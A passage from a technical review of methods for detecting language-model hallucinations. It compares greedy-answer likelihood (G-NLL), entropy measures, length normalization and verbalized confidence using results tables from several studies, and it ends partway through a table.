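If the model is well calibrated, its top answer is right 55 per cent of the time on the first question and 60 per cent on the second, even though entropy makes the second look much more doubtful. The standard experiment grades the top answer, so a detector should use the probability of that answer. In this respect the zero-one measure fits the task better than entropy does, which seems a stronger argument for it than the formal derivation. The argument depends on calibration, which Nakkiran and colleagues found in nearly all base models but not in every chat model. The measure also treats each wording as a separate answer, so "Athens" and "It's Athens" compete for probability. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores meaning.

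The derivation doesn't determine which measure to use, because other proper rules give other measures. Applied to a whole distribution, the Brier score leads to $1 - \sum p^2$, the chance that two fresh answers differ. This is 0.58 for the Paris example and is close to what consistency methods estimate. A separate reason to look beyond the logarithmic score is an older criticism, repeated in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), that this score has no upper limit and reacts strongly to small changes in the predicted probabilities. But the alternatives that study uses to train language models are strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution gets the best expected score. The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, since any forecast that gives the right answer the highest probability does equally well. That would make it a poor rule for training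 a model, though it matters less for judging one answer.

Both derivations also leave something out. The full version averages the score over all the models that the same training data might have produced, weighted by how probable each one is. The total then splits into two parts. One part is the entropy, or one minus the top probability, and it reflects the spread of the given model's own answers. The other part, called epistemic uncertainty, reflects how far the other models would disagree. Under the zero-one score it equals

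$$p(y^* \mid x) - \mathrm{E}\bigl[p(\tilde{y}^* \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $\tilde{y}^*$ is another model's most likely answer, and $p$ is still the probability under the given model. If the given model puts 0.9 on one date, and half of the other models prefer a date to which it gives 0.05, this part is $0.9 - 0.475 = 0.425$. The part that the detector uses is only 0.1.

Averaging over models with billions of parameters is impractical, so Aichberger and colleagues omit this part, as the entropy methods do. As a result, they probably miss some of the consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that two companies' models seldom shared such errors, so disagreement between models may carry information that neither measure uses. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because models from different companies are not trained on the same data.

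### Approximating the most likely answer

The NLL of the most likely answer puts questions in the same order as one minus its probability, so it can stand in for that measure. The remaining problem is to find the most likely answer. Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy one, which gives

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding does not always produce the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 or "Athens" with probability 0.4. After "The", the most likely completion has probability 0.4, so the full answer has probability 0.24. After "Athens", the model stops with probability 0.9, so the one-word answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks "The" and misses the more likely answer. Beam search with two beams would keep both first tokens and find it.

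To support the choice of target, Aichberger and colleagues prove how many samples are enough to estimate each quantity. For the most likely answer, the procedure is to draw $N$ answers and keep the highest log-likelihood. Let $P_\epsilon$ be the total probability of all answers whose log-likelihood is within $\epsilon$ of the best. One draw misses this set with probability $1 - P_\epsilon$, and $N$ draws all miss it with probability $(1 - P_\epsilon)^N$. To keep that below $\delta$, it is enough to have

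$$N \ge \frac{1}{P_\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The estimate of the entropy is an average of $N$ negative log-likelihoods. If every possible answer has a log-likelihood between $a$ and $b$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, when

$$N \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

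Suppose we want an error of at most 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence. If the answers near the top together have 30 per cent of the probability, ten draws are enough to estimate the top answer's log-likelihood. If log-likelihoods range over 10 units, the formula for the entropy requires 738 draws. The full theorem also allows draws from a different distribution, such as the model at a low temperature. This can help find the top answer, but we then have to reweight every draw to estimate the entropy, which can make that estimate much noisier.

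Both formulas give sample sizes that are sufficient but may not be necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case for a given range. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that entropy needs hundreds of samples, and ten may be plenty for a question with two plausible answers. The assumption that log-likelihoods are bounded is nearly always true, but it is much less useful for long text because the range grows with the length of the answer.

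Finding the most likely answer by sampling also gets hard when a model can word a reply in many ways. If that answer and those close to it in likelihood together have only 0.1 per cent of the probability, the first formula requires about 3,000 draws. The theorem covers only random draws, so its guarantee does not extend to G-NLL, which uses one greedy pass.

Aichberger and colleagues simulated random distributions over sequences of two to four tokens, with vocabularies of 20 and 100 tokens, and gave most of the probability to a few tokens, as language models tend to do. These spaces are small enough to list every sequence and find the most likely one. Greedy decoding found it in every configuration except one, where beam search with two beams did. Entropy estimates from few samples varied widely, and more so for longer sequences. Even the longest sequences, at four tokens, were only the length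 of a short phrase, much shorter than a full sentence.

### The experiment

The test used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. Unlike most language models, Falcon Mamba is not a transformer. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems. Each model answered once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence.

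Aichberger and colleagues scored short answers both by word overlap with the reference and by having Llama 3.1 70B judge them. They scored sentence-length answers only with the Llama judge. This gives three tests per model and 18 settings in all, with each result averaged over the three datasets.

The rivals were five entropies, each computed from ten sampled answers. Aichberger and colleagues picked the best of three sampling temperatures for them on separate questions. G-NLL has nothing to tune. These are the average AUROCs over the six models:

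| Score | Short answers, word overlap | Short answers, LLM judge | Full sentences, LLM judge | All 18 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.779 | 0.691 | 0.563 | 0.677 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalized | 0.799 | 0.705 | 0.563 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.795 | 0.701 | 0.574 | 0.690 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.808 | 0.709 | 0.591 | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | 0.807 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.707 |
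| G-NLL | 0.826 | 0.720 | 0.617 | 0.721 |

G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 18 settings, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.723 against 0.722. It lost all three settings with the instruction-tuned 70B Llama, the strongest model in the test. The short-answer losses were narrow (0.792 against 0.799 and 0.699 against 0.709), but on full sentences it scored 0.562 against 0.600 for discrete semantic entropy. It also lost on full sentences with both versions of Falcon Mamba, by 0.012 and 0.014.

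G-NLL's average lead over the best rival is 0.014, which would hardly change how many wrong answers a filter catches, so the result is better read as a tie in accuracy. But G-NLL uses only the answer that the system had to generate anyway, while every rival needed ten more answers, and the three semantic entropies also had to group them by meaning. This makes G-NLL the better choice if the two approaches rank answers about equally well.

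Despite the tie, G-NLL had a larger lead on base models than on instruction-tuned ones. Over the three base models, G-NLL averaged 0.730 and discrete semantic entropy 0.708. Over the three instruction-tuned models, the averages were 0.711 and 0.707. On full sentences from instruction-tuned models, the setting closest to what a chat user sees, discrete semantic entropy was ahead, 0.613 to 0.597. This is roughly what we'd expect if instruction tuning damages calibration, though three models of each kind are too few to establish this.

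The results also varied by dataset: G-NLL had a higher AUROC than the best entropy measure on TriviaQA (0.725 against 0.708), but was about level with discrete semantic entropy on Natural Questions (0.669 against 0.671). SVAMP has only about 300 test questions, so an AUROC on it has a standard error of roughly 0.03, yet it counts as much in the averages as the other two datasets, which have over 3,000 questions each.

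The results were similar on a second metric, the accuracy of the answers that remain after a system discards the 20 per cent that a score ranks as most uncertain. This accuracy averaged 0.729 with G-NLL and 0.720 with length-normalized predictive entropy, the best of the rival scores on this metric. The difference is about one more correct answer in every hundred kept.

The five measures compared with G-NLL were all entropies of sampled answers. The comparison didn't include P(True), stated confidence or probes, so the results support G-NLL only against that family of methods.

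### What makes a likelihood baseline weak

Other detectors used sequence likelihood before G-NLL. Aichberger and colleagues credit the same score, under the name maximum sequence probability, to LM-Polygraph, an uncertainty estimation toolkit that Fadeeva and others released in 2023. Several other papers used sequence likelihood as a baseline or as part of a method. Aichberger and colleagues add the derivation and the argument that the likelihood should come from the most likely answer. They say earlier work often took it from an arbitrary one.

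One experiment on short TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B changed only how the model produced the answer whose likelihood served as the score. Random sampling did much worse than greedy decoding, and beam search did slightly better. Sampling hurts because the negative log-likelihood of a random answer equals the predictive entropy only on average, so a single sample gives a noisy estimate. For example, a model that is sure of Athens may happen to write "The capital is Athens", and the lower likelihood of that wording makes the answer look doubtful.

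Beam search did less well in a larger test by Aichberger and colleagues, who repeated their main experiment with answers from a five-beam search and graded those answers as well. On short answers, the average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.826 to 0.832 with grading by word overlap and from 0.720 to 0.723 with grading by the judge. On full sentences it fell for all six models, from an average of 0.617 to 0.572, below the 0.583 for discrete semantic entropy in the same test. They conclude that beam search does not significantly improve results and that greedy decoding is good enough, which is fair for short answers.

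The drop on sentences is hard to reconcile with the theory, though, because a closer approximation to the most likely answer should work better. The drop may occur because beam search finds the most likely wording of the whole sentence, and most of that wording has nothing to do with the fact being checked.

Length normalization weakened the score in every one of the 18 settings. The loss was about 0.01 on short answers, but on full sentences the average fell from 0.617 to 0.547. Aichberger and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes the few improbable tokens that carry most of the information. Suppose one token in an answer carries the fact and all the others have a probability of 0.95:

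| Probability of the fact | Tokens in the answer | NLL | NLL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.109 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 1.56 | 0.195 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 2.18 | 0.109 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 2.00 | 0.067 |

The normalized score doesn't distinguish the doubtful fact in 20 tokens from the safer one in eight. The raw score does, but it ranks the safer fact in 30 tokens as riskier than the doubtful one in eight. Neither score is right in general, so the dilution argument alone doesn't show that the raw score should perform better. The raw score may also benefit from length itself, if models write longer answers when they are wrong. Comparing the two scores can't separate this effect from dilution.

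The choice of baseline can therefore decide the outcome of a comparison. Over all 18 settings, the normalized likelihood of the greedy answer averaged 0.691, discrete semantic entropy 0.707, and the raw likelihood 0.721. Grouping samples by meaning thus appears to help when the baseline is the normalized likelihood, but not when it is the raw likelihood. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) also found the raw likelihood well ahead of the normalized version on average, at 0.715 against 0.646, with five older models. With one of them, Gemma 7B, the normalized version was better on all three datasets.

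### Why normalization helps the entropies

Normalization had the opposite effect on the sampling methods, raising the average score of predictive entropy from 0.677 to 0.689 and that of semantic entropy from 0.690 to 0.703.

Low-probability tokens probably mean different things in greedy and sampled answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a token with a probability of 0.3 shows that the model had no strong preference at that point. In a sampled answer, a token with a probability of 0.01 may just be an unlucky draw. Because the logarithmic score has no upper limit, one long or odd sample can then dominate an average of ten. Dividing by length limits this effect, but it improved predictive entropy only on short answers and made no difference to its average on full sentences.

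Semantic entropy gives another reason to normalize likelihoods by length, because the likelihoods determine the weight of each group of answers. Suppose nine of ten samples are eight-token sentences naming Athens, all worded differently, each with a likelihood of 0.02. The tenth is the single word "Paris", with a likelihood of 0.18. The raw likelihoods add up to 0.18 for each city, so the two cities count as equally probable and the entropy is 0.69. This underweights Athens, because the sentences have so many possible wordings that the sample covers only a small part of their total probability. After normalization, each sentence has a weight of 0.61, Athens gets 97 per cent of the total, and the entropy falls to 0.14. Counting the answers gives Athens 90 per cent and an entropy of 0.33.

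Normalization therefore brings the weights closer to a plain count, which gave the best of the five entropies. This supports the view that length normalization corrects a problem that sampling creates. The greedy answer does not have that problem, so normalizing its likelihood by length removes information unnecessarily.

### Using more than one likely answer

Nguyen, Gupta and Le accept most of the argument for probabilities but object that one answer is not always enough. A model may give its top answer a fairly high probability while several different answers remain plausible. They propose a score called PRO, which uses the $K$ most likely answers, with probabilities $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$:

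$$\mathrm{PRO}(x) = -\log p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

The formula comes from a lower bound on the entropy. Every answer outside the top $K$ has a probability of at most $p_K$, so its negative log-likelihood is at least $-\log p_K$. Replacing each of those negative log-likelihoods with $-\log p_K$ can only lower the total, and rearranging the result gives PRO. When $K = 1$, PRO is the negative log-likelihood of the most likely answer, and when $K$ covers every answer, it is the predictive entropy. For the Paris, Rome and London distribution, PRO is 0.69 with one answer, 0.80 with two and 0.94 with all three.

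PRO keeps only the answers whose probability is above a threshold, so $K$ varies from question to question. It averaged 0.739 over 15 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.715 for the single likelihood. The largest gain was for Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, where PRO scored 0.802 and the single likelihood 0.684. Using the top two answers gave 0.795 in that case.

But PRO starts from ten generated answers, so it loses most of the saving. Nguyen, Gupta and Le also chose the threshold separately for each combination, using about 100 labelled questions. They suggest a default of 0.4 for anyone without labelled data, but the best thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.90, so it is hard to predict how well one default would work.

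### Weighting the tokens that matter

The trouble with full sentences is that most of their tokens carry no fact. Several methods address this directly by giving each token a weight:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Weights of 1 give the NLL and weights of $1/T$ give its normalized version. Ideally the weights would be 1 for the tokens that state the fact and 0 for the rest. In the earlier eight-token sentence about Greece, where "Athens" has a probability of 0.62, these weights would give a score of 0.48, the same as for the one-word answer.

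The methods differ in how they choose the weights. Duan and others (2024) and Bakman and others (2024) use a separate transformer model to estimate how much each token or phrase matters. Zhang and others (2023) give more weight to names and other key terms, which they identify with a program. Yaldiz and others train the scoring function instead of designing it.

It is harder to say whether a weighted likelihood beats the plain G-NLL. Nguyen, Gupta and Le describe the methods of the first three groups as simple but only moderately effective, without testing them. Aichberger and colleagues mention weighting as related work but leave it out of their experiment. The idea is sensible, but using an extra model to choose the weights brings back some of the computation and possible errors that the single-answer approach avoids.

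Asking for a short answer is a cruder way to get the same effect, since nearly all the tokens in "Athens" express the fact. With the same judge and the same questions, G-NLL averaged 0.720 on short answers and 0.617 on full sentences. Part of this gap may come from the answers, because the two sets contain different errors. The gap is still about seven times G-NLL's lead over the best entropy measure, and a system that must write in full sentences can separately generate a short answer and use its likelihood as the score.

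## The case for asking the model how confident it is

The likelihood of an answer depends partly on its wording, which is one reason it detects hallucinations less well in full sentences than in short phrases. Another way to score a single answer is to ask the model how likely the answer is to be right. The model's reply, written as a number or a phrase, is its verbalized confidence.

### Five ways to ask

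Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested all the common forms of the question. This table condenses their prompts and adds made-up outputs for the question about Greece:

| Form | Prompt, condensed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | Give your best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is right. | Athens, 0.95 |
| Number in a second turn | (After the answer "Athens") Give the probability that your guess is right. | 0.90 |
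| Several candidates | Give your four best guesses, each with its probability. | Athens 0.90, Thessaloniki 0.05, Patras 0.02, Sparta 0.01 |
| Words | Give your best guess, and pick the phrase from this list that fits how likely it is to be right. | Athens, "very likely" |
| P(True) | Proposed answer: Athens. Is it (A) True or (B) False? | "(A)", with token probability 0.97 |

The model can state its confidence in the same call that produces the answer. Asking for it in a second turn takes another short call, but can score an existing answer. When there are several candidate answers, the system returns the one with the highest stated probability and uses that probability as the confidence.

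Confidence stated in words must be converted into numbers. Tian and colleagues used the probabilities that 123 people assigned to each phrase in an online survey. They also tried replacing these with the share of answers given with each phrase that were correct on separate graded questions. The list of phrases varies between studies. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) uses 16, from "certain" to "impossible".

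P(True) needs more access than the other forms because its score is a token probability, which doesn't appear in the text. Tian and colleagues could not get token probabilities from most of their models, so they asked the true-or-false question repeatedly and used the share of "True" replies. That works on any model, but it takes repeated queries instead of one.

### What asking offers

Asking a model how confident it is requires access only to its text output. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, calls verbalized confidence the only measure available for many widely deployed models. This overlooks sampling, which also needs only text, but sampling ten answers takes ten calls. A stated number usually adds a few tokens to one call, and a person can read it without converting it.

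*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that token probabilities describe uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, whereas someone who thinks a vaccine will probably work is unsure about the claim itself. A stated confidence should therefore be the same for "Athens" and for "The capital city of Greece is Athens."

Likelihood can also mislead when a question has many right answers, not just many phrasings of one answer. Lin and colleagues, for example, asked for any prime number below 208. A model that knew all 46 and was equally likely to give any of them would assign each a probability of about 0.02, so its likelihood would make a correct answer look like a guess. Semantic entropy would fail here too, because the 46 answers all have different meanings.

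### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic. They wrote 21 kinds of task, split them into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format, and measured how often GPT-3 was right on each sub-task. That accuracy became the training label for every question in the sub-task, so the model learned from about 10,000 examples how often it got each type of question right. They trained it only on addition and subtraction and tested it on other problems. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

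| Score | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Normalized likelihood of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| P(True), after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly best where questions had several right answers, as expected from the argument about claims. On multiplication and division, where each question has one right answer and few ways to word it, sequence likelihood was much better, and stated confidence did no better than giving every answer the same confidence.

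Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true. They sampled answers to trivia questions, story completions, arithmetic, mathematics problems and programming tasks from Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, then showed the model one answer and asked whether it was true. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. Adding solved examples to the prompt mostly improved calibration and had little effect on AUROC. Showing the model several of its own samples before asking about one of them helped significantly.

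Tian and colleagues moved the question to chat models. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A GPT model marked the answers. These are the expected calibration errors for GPT-3.5:

| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that gave the most common answer | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
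| P(True), estimated from repeated replies | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Number with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four candidates with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Words, with the survey's meanings | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that verbalized confidence is often better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. But the first row, which represents those probabilities, measures self-consistency, and the experiment did not test the likelihood of a single answer.

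The improvement was also mostly in calibration. They measure ranking by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, which they call AUC, but it is not AUROC. For GPT-3.5, a confidence number stated with the answer scored 0.879 on TriviaQA, against 0.869 for the share of samples. On SciQ it scored 0.744 against 0.752. It did much better on TruthfulQA, with 0.545 against 0.418. For Llama 2 70B and Claude 1, the stated number ranked TriviaQA and SciQ answers worse than the share of samples did.

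### Measurements on current models

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an answer and a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). They used 1,000 exam questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and TruthfulQA in its multiple-choice form. The figures are averages over the three:

| Model | Most common number | Share of answers with it | Share with the top three numbers | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
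|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 0.74 | 0.17 |

An AUROC of 0.88 is high for this field. But Dai and Wang didn't run any other detector on the same answers, so their results can't show whether asking the model how confident it is works better than using sequence likelihood.

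Kumaran did compare the two, with worse results for stated confidence. He gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B, all without reasoning, multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), then separately asked each model to rate its confidence. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, a rating from 0 to 100 had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, and a choice among ten labelled levels had 0.53 to 0.65. The calibrated probability of the chosen option had 0.62 to 0.80. Multiple choice is probably the format that suits likelihood best, because the answer is a single letter and its likelihood doesn't depend on phrasing.

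But the format isn't the whole explanation. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), the answer was also a single label, for the sentiment of a sentence, the topic of a question or the type of a product match. With Qwen3-32B, the stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.661 and a calibration error of 0.235, compared with 0.623 and 0.283 for the probability of the label. Neither score was good, and which one ranks answers better seems to depend on the model and the task.

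*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests calibration on newer commercial models. Each of the 15 models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, finding a particular word in a well-known book, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models were prompted for an answer and a probability in a structured format, and told that 25 means a random guess among four options.

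The main metric is the Brier score, which depends on both accuracy and confidence. For comparison, the last column gives $a(1-a)$, the score of a model that always stated its own average accuracy $a$.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
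| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.749 | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.758 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

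Most of these models did better than a constant, so their numbers carry information, but it is less clear how much of it concerns individual questions. A model could do well by giving 25 to every question about a kiosk and 95 to every calculation, without being able to tell which of its calculations were wrong. ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't report AUROC, within categories or overall.

### Do reasoning models state better confidence?

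Newer models are mostly better at stating how confident they should be. Accuracy on ConfidenceBench rose by less than two points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, while the calibration error halved. The exception is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the worst score of all.

The evidence that reasoning itself improves stated confidence is much weaker. The three GPT-5 settings give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in reasoning effort. The Brier score improved by 0.024 from low to standard effort and then stopped improving. The standard deviation over the three runs was 0.016 at low effort, so the gain is only slightly larger than the noise. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, was worse at ranking its answers by confidence than Llama 4 Maverick, which doesn't reason before it answers. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the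 stated confidence scores bunched together whether reasoning was on or off.

### When the numbers bunch together

The models that Dai and Wang tested used only between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a model gets ten questions right and ten wrong. It states 95 per cent confidence in nine of the right answers and seven of the wrong ones, and 70 per cent in the other four.

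| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 | 7 |
| 70% | 1 | 3 |

There are 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 27 of them the wrong answer has the lower confidence, as it should, and in 7 the right answer does. The other 66 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is $(27 + 33)/100 = 0.60$. It is low mainly because of the ties. If a finer score broke all of them in the right direction, the AUROC would be 0.93.

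Ties also leave a user with few cut-offs to choose from. Here the only useful one is to withhold the four answers at 70 per cent, after which seven of the remaining sixteen are wrong. Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same problem in a real system. On one sentiment dataset, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence scores and gave exactly 95 to more than half of its answers. When 23.6 per cent of the answers were withheld, 97.9 per cent of the rest were correct. Getting above 98 per cent required moving to the next available cut-off, which withheld 39.7 per cent.

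Bunched confidence scores can also distort an evaluation. Some studies plot accuracy against the share of answers withheld and measure the area under the curve, setting accuracy to 1 by convention when the system withholds everything. Joining the points with straight lines gives the example above an area of 0.73, but gives 0.75 to a model that put 95 per cent on all twenty answers, because its curve is one straight line from 0.5 to 1. Using steps instead, which hold accuracy constant until the next real cut-off, gives 0.55 and 0.50, which sensibly ranks the example higher. In the tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, agreement among four samples had the best area of five methods with straight lines and the worst with steps. AUROC with ties counted as half doesn't have this flaw, since a constant score always gets 0.5.

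Stated confidence scores probably bunch because of the model's habits with number tokens. Dai and Wang found that 94 per cent of GPT-5.2's scores were multiples of five, and 77 per cent still were when the scale ran from 0 to 73. Sampling at a temperature of 1 reduced the bunching only a little. GPT-5.2 reached an AUROC of 0.88 with 21 different scores, so a coarse score can still rank answers well if the model assigns the few values appropriately.

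Several remedies produce finer scores. One is to ask repeatedly and average the numbers. With four samples, this raised the AUROC in the classification tests from 0.661 to 0.678, at four times the cost. Merdjanovska and colleagues propose reading the probabilities of the digits instead. If $t(d)$ is the probability that the model gives to the digit $d$ in the tens place, and $u(d)$ its probability in the units place, the confidence is

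$$10\sum_{d} d\,t(d) + \sum_{d} d\,u(d)$$

Suppose the model writes 95. For the first digit, it assigned a probability of 0.8 to 9 and 0.2 to 8. For the second, it assigned 0.7 to 5 and 0.3 to 0. The score is $72 + 16 + 3.5 = 91.5$. Treating the two digits as independent, as the formula does, is an approximation.

On the sentiment dataset, this replaced the eight values with 630, and the user could exceed 98 per cent accuracy by withholding 28.1 per cent of the answers. However, the average AUROC rose only to 0.670, and the method needs token probabilities, so it loses the main practical advantage of asking the model for its confidence.

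### How much the prompt matters

How the question is asked affects calibration far more than ranking. In the tests of GPT-3.5 on SciQ, the calibration error ranged from 0.065 when the prompt asked for four candidates to 0.340 when it used a second turn. The ranking measure differed less between those two prompts, at 0.763 and 0.677. In the classification tests, asking for two candidates gave the best AUROC, 0.689, at a little over twice the cost of asking for a bare label.

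The scale also matters. Dai and Wang compared five ranges, from 0–5 to 0–100, and all seven models did better with 0–20 than with 0–100. They measured metacognitive efficiency, a ratio from psychology meant to compare how well confidence tracks correctness with how well the model does the task. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 raised it from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. As printed, the formulas compute both parts of the ratio from the stated confidences, so a gain of 0.03 is hard to interpret. Every model did worse with a scale from 60 to 100, because the numbers crowded even closer to the top. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a careful forecaster changed almost nothing.

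Asking the model to rate something other than its confidence may work better. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task took and their ability to do it. Effort and ability ratings usually predicted errors better than confidence ratings. On average, the best of the seven ratings had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence did.

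Picking the best of seven ratings on the same data exaggerates the gain. Some of the gain may also come from mixing tasks, since a model that rates chess problems as more work than trivia can predict errors without judging any single answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for outside ratings of difficulty, and the model's own ratings kept most of their predictive value. More elaborate prompts for confidence closed much of the gap on the newest models. For GPT-5.2 mini, asking for four candidate answers gave an AUROC of 0.89, the same as the plain ability rating.

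### Confidence or commitment

Kumaran questions whether stated confidence estimates correctness at all. After each model had answered and rated its confidence, he showed it the answer again and let it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median gap in AUROC between predicting the choice and predicting correctness was 0.13 for confidence stated as labelled levels and 0.20 for confidence stated as numbers, compared with 0.02 for the option probabilities. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern for stated confidence.

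The gap could appear even if the stated number were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. If the model withheld every answer below some threshold, the number would predict the choice perfectly and correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed from the stated confidence everything it shared with the calibrated option probability. The remainder still predicted the choice, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. Stated confidence therefore added very little information about correctness beyond the likelihood, at least for these models on multiple-choice questions.

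An older objection, noted by Kadavath and colleagues, is that a model tends to find its own samples more plausible, which makes judging them harder. The computation that produced a wrong answer will often also lead the model to rate it as correct. The usual reply is to show the model other samples or ask it for several candidates before it judges an answer. Models also don't always rate their wrong answers as correct. When Tan and colleagues tested P(True) on consistent errors, it still ranked answers well above chance.

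The most common complaint about stated confidence is that models are overconfident. When Gemini 3.1 Pro said it was 100 per cent confident, it was right 79 per cent of the time, and when GPT-5.2 said 95 per cent, it was right 85 per cent of the time. Many researchers blame training on human preferences. Tian and colleagues found that this training generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2's token probabilities, so it is as much a problem for sequence likelihood as for stated confidence. They proposed verbalized confidence as a remedy. The measurements on current models can't isolate the cause of the overconfidence, because they include no versions without that training.

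Overconfidence matters less than bunching for detecting errors, because a few graded examples can correct overconfidence without changing how the answers are ranked. Fitting a single parameter reduced GPT-3.5's calibration error on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084. Kadavath and colleagues likewise found that a simple temperature adjustment corrected most of the miscalibration in their preference-trained models.

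### Training models to state confidence

If a model's stated confidence is poor because nothing in its training rewarded getting it right, training should improve it. Lin and colleagues showed that this is possible, but their method has limits. Each question's label was the model's accuracy on the whole sub-task, so an easy sum such as 10 × 10 could get a low label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. The trained model also seemed to use only numbers that had appeared in its training data, so such training could reproduce the bunching. Lin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled. Others have trained models to use phrases instead of numbers. *UNCLE* (2025) compares training with prompting for long answers.

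A less demanding option is to leave the model unchanged and learn what its confidence phrases mean. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) first collected 115 phrases from psychology studies, with the average probability that people attach to each. Scoring GPT-4o's answers on GSM8K with these human values gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. They then used graded answers to fit a new value for each phrase, with 300 training questions per dataset. On SciQ, the fitted value of "very likely" for GPT-4o was 0.36, compared with 0.85 for people, and the value of "likely" was exactly zero, compared with 0.66. Such extreme values may partly reflect a small number of examples.

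This is one of the few studies that compares verbalized confidence with G-NLL and perplexity directly, and the fitted phrases had the highest AUROC in five settings out of six:

| Dataset and model | Fitted phrases | G-NLL | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
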